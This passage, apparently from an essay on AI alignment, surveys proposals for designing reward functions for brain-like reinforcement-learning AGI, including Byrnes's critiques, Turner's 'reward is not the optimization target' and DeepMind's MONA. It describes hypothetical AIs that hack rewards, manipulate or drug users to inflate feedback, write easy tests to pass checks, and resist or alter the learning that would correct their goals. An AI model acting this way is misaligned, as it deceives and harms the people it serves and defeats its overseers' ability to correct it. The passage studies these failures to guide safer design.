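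This makes risky rebellion unattractive, but it doesn't make reward hacking impossible, although the commenter thinks it does. If the AI were 95% sure of success, rebellion would be worth 0.95, and it would rebel unless the owners offered a larger reward. The formula also assumes that training produces an AI with this attitude to risk, and the commenter accepts that some empirical questions remain. Byrnes, answering a different suggestion, distinguishes a description of what an AI should want from code that computes its reward. A formula can leave out the hardest part, which is finding the things it refers to inside a model the AI has learned for itself.

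### Putting a value in directly

Engineers might avoid that difficulty by finding the right concept after the AI has learned it, instead of defining it in code. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes suggests finding the pattern of activity that represents "human flourishing" and editing the critic so the pattern has a very high valence. The engineers would then stop further changes to the critic, or at least prevent the desire for human flourishing from fading and any other desire from becoming as strong. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed something similar in 2022.

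Byrnes argues that such an AI wouldn't choose to satisfy itself by learning to believe that everyone is flourishing, because it would judge that plan by the values it has now. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't protect it from a supervillain by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and learning to call that the moon. This is a good reply to the worry about deliberate self-deception, but people often fool themselves without planning to.

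A worse problem is picking the wrong pattern. Suppose the engineers find one that is active at 0.6 when the AI thinks about people flourishing, and at 0.9 when it thinks about people on video saying the words "human flourishing". If they give the pattern a weight of 10, a plan to improve people's lives scores 6 and a plan to produce such videos scores 9. Even the right concept may stop fitting once the AI knows much more than it did when the engineers chose it, or can do things no one has done before. For example, it might have to decide whether people whose brains it has altered are flourishing. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this approach since 2023.

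### Correcting learned values often or seldom

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that the AI has to keep updating its beliefs, but that engineers could slow or stop the learning that brings its desires closer to the reward. Freezing the critic is the extreme case, in which that learning stops.

Suppose the business AI dislikes hacking, because its owners caught every early attempt, but likes sending spam, because spam once brought in orders. It now tries both. The hack goes unnoticed and earns a reward of 1, while the spam drives customers away and earns −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value it assigns to each action moves halfway toward the reward that action earned.

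| Action | Value before | Reward | Value with correction | Value without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a bank | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Sending spam | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Correction fixes the AI's mistake about spam but ruins its good attitude toward hacking. If the reward function has loopholes, frequent correction teaches the AI to exploit them. If correction is rare, the AI keeps whatever values it learned early on and may apply them badly in new situations. An intermediate rate doesn't avoid the problem, because it could produce some of both failures.

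Byrnes would prefer to turn correction off selectively, which is how he thinks human compassion works. In his theory, a learned detector of other people updates only when simple innate cues, such as a face or a voice, show that somebody is present. At other times it still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't change, so most of us don't learn to stop caring about absent friends. A business AI could similarly update its attitude toward customers only when it receives reliable evidence about them. But someone would have to write a rule for recognizing reliable evidence, and the AI could look for loopholes in that rule too.

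The AI may also have its own preference about whether it is corrected. A man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because he would then stop working toward disarmament. Similarly, an AI with long-term goals has a reason to avoid experiences that would change those goals, or to alter its own learning rates. Engineers would welcome this only if the AI's values were good.

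### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton propose a more flexible reward in their 2025 essay on the era of experience. A neural network would combine measurements from the world according to what the user wants. It might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for the request "improve my fitness", or exam results for "help me learn Spanish". The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. Silver has said that an AI told to make paperclips would change course once its paperclips began to distress people, though he says making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

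Byrnes replies that an AI could raise the user's step count by attaching their fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and improve exam results by bribing the examiner. Feedback from the user is one more measurement, which the AI could improve by threatening or drugging the user. As he understands the proposal, the network might choose among combinations of 100 measurements. He argues that a clever method of choosing doesn't help if every combination is dangerous to maximize.

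Silver and Sutton's design would correct many ordinary mistakes. A user would notice and complain if their tracker were on a paint shaker, and a weak AI couldn't stop them. Byrnes's objection matters for an AI that can control the user, and Silver and Sutton's essay doesn't explain how the reward would remain safe in that case.

Researchers at DeepMind have tested a different remedy called MONA, which rewards each step based on an overseer's approval instead of the step's later results. In small experiments, it prevented some multi-step cheating, such as writing easy tests for a program and then a program that passes only those tests. Byrnes thinks MONA would limit an AI too much, because an AI that never learns from distant results can't discover long-term strategies that its overseers don't already understand. MONA's designers consider this limitation a safety feature.

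### Whether reward determines what an agent wants

All these designs assume that the choice of reward strongly affects what an AI comes to want. Turner questioned this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward changes how likely an action is to recur, but nothing in the actor's learning rule makes the agent want reward, or even know that reward exists. A business AI that earns rewards by serving customers might come to care about customers, and refuse to hack the bank for the same reason that some people refuse drugs. Turner later wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers led him to waste thousands of hours.

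Byrnes partly agrees. In a reply to a commenter, he says most such algorithms would produce a reward-maximizing agent after unlimited time in a small world it had fully explored, but that "all bets are off" otherwise. He and Turner differ mainly on how strongly continued learning pulls an agent toward its reward. Byrnes compares this pull to a river's tendency to flow into the sea, and expects an AI to find its way around most barriers.

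*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which more varied training tasks make training more likely to favor agents that think about reward, even if such thinking is rare at first. This makes sense because a habit such as answering emails politely helps with only a few tasks, while finding out what earns reward and doing it helps with all of them. The model doesn't show that real agents behave this way.

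Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that an AI seeking it would please its trainers without extra reasoning. An AI that wants to promote art would first have to work out that pleasing them helps. But several goals close to reward are also simple and need no such reasoning, so even strong pressure from training might not produce an AI that wants exactly the reward its engineers specified.

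Other skeptics expect that learning human preferences will be enough. Developers can train a reward model on people's judgments, as they do for chatbots, or infer what people want from their behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Byrnes includes inverse reinforcement learning in the field he wants to create. However, he expects a capable AI to find unusual situations in which a trained reward model gives absurdly high scores. Engineers could penalize the AI for seeking unfamiliar situations, but that would also discourage new ideas.

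Defenders of learned preferences can reply that an AI forms its values while it is still too weak to force or fool anybody. Good behavior may then be the only way to get approval, so the AI might come to value the behavior and later protect that value. This hope is reasonable if early values last, but on Byrnes's account continued correction would gradually erase them. A related suggestion is to build an AI that treats reward as uncertain evidence of what is valuable. Such an AI might hesitate before doing anything irreversible, at least while it remained uncertain.

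### How researchers might find better rewards

Byrnes wants researchers to write down specific reward functions, in code or something close to it, so that others can look for ways to exploit them. He thinks a good one probably exists, because human reward functions sometimes produce people who are very capable and kind. His own work starts from human social instincts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists three ways this could go wrong: the AI might care about the wrong beings, its honesty might depend on people having enough power to hold it to account, or its long-term goals might eventually override its wish to behave well.

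Neuroscience could help even if engineers don't want to copy human motives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes inferring the brain's own loss functions, the quantities that its learning minimizes. But different loss functions can lead to the same behavior, so recordings of an adult brain might fit several. A map of the steering circuits could narrow the choice by showing which cells send teaching signals and where those signals go. In Asterisk, Marblestone argues that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from learning how the steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain. He calls this the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, in contrast to Sutton's "bitter lesson". Researchers would also need recordings and experiments that interfere with the circuits, because a wiring map wouldn't show what each signal means or how strong it is.

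Researchers could also run simulations in which many agents interact, and look for reward functions that make the agents cooperate, as one commenter suggested. Byrnes thinks they first need a theory of which kinds of reward function include some good ones. Trial and error could then set the strengths of the drives. He wouldn't know how to guess these, since people with an extremely strong or weak version of almost any innate drive end up badly off. But a simulation can also select for the wrong thing. For example, agents that learned compassion among other AIs might care about AIs and be indifferent to people.
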